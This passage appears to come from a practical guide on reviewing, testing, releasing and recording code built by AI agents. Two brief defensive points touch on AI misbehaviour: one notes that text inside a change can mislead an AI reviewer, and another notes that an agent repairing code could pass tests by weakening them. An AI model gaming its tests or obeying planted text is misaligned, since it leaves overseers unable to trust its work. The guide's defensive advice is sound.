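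Having a second model review the code can help. In Wu's study of six models, the best single model produced a working and secure solution for 25.1% of the tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 44.0%, so different models avoid different flaws. Wu and colleagues infer that one model reviewing another's work would catch more flaws, but they didn't test this. Text in the change can mislead an AI reviewer, as AI Now's README did. A person who understands the system should make the final decision on code that controls access, payments or keys.

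### Testing forbidden behaviour

The reviewer turns each requirement into an action that should fail. To test the export, one customer requests another's order, a signed-out visitor requests any order, and a customer whose account is suspended tries to export an old order. Another test searches the exported file for internal notes.

A test that has never failed might not be testing anything. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired version. A reviewer can do the same by removing the ownership check from a test copy of the code and confirming that the two-customer test fails.

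The agent can draft these tests, but the reviewer should decide what they must prove. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 35B was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively for unstated security needs, and that it wrote less secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol is a generally stronger model, so the comparison doesn't prove that more testing caused the difference in security. If the same agent then repairs the code, the reviewer can make the test files read-only so that the agent can't pass the tests by weakening them.

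### Releasing gradually

A gradual release limits how many people an undetected flaw can affect. The owner first turns on the export for test accounts, then for a few customers, and then for everyone. The website should record who exported which order, because a flaw that lets customers export other people's orders produces no error message. A customer who exports orders belonging to 40 other people would stand out in that record.

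The owner also needs a way to turn the feature off without publishing a new version. Reverting the code is often enough, but it doesn't restore data the new version has already changed or retrieve a file a stranger has downloaded. A change to a database's structure therefore needs a tested backup before even the first small release.

### Recording private tools

A private tool still needs a review, though a shorter one. Its owner can state what it may read and send, ask another person or model to review the code, and test it on copies of a few files. An owner who can't read code can at least restrict the tool's access to folders and the network, and watch what it does to the copies.

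Private tools often last longer than their owners expect. Manus suggests recurring jobs such as tidying the Downloads folder every morning or producing a weekly report. Six months later, the owner may have forgotten which script does this and which key it uses. A one-page record, made on the day the tool is first used, is enough to find and remove it:

| Entry | Example for a meeting-subtitle app |
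|---|---|
| Owner | The person who asked the agent to build it |
| Purpose | Subtitles for calls with one overseas supplier |
| Access | Microphone, one transcript folder |
| Outside services | A translation service, using its own key with a spending limit |
| How it starts | By hand only |
| Removal date | The end of the supplier contract |

On the removal date, the owner either reviews the tool again or deletes it. Deleting only the app may leave behind its key, saved transcripts, microphone permission and scheduled jobs, so the record should list where each is. For a browser agent's spreadsheet script, the equivalent step is to withdraw the script's permission to use the account.

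If a second person starts using the app or it begins to handle customers' data before that date, the owner should move its code into a shared repository and give it the full review. A business can ask employees to report such tools without punishing them for building them, since an employee who expects to be punished will probably keep the tool and not report it.
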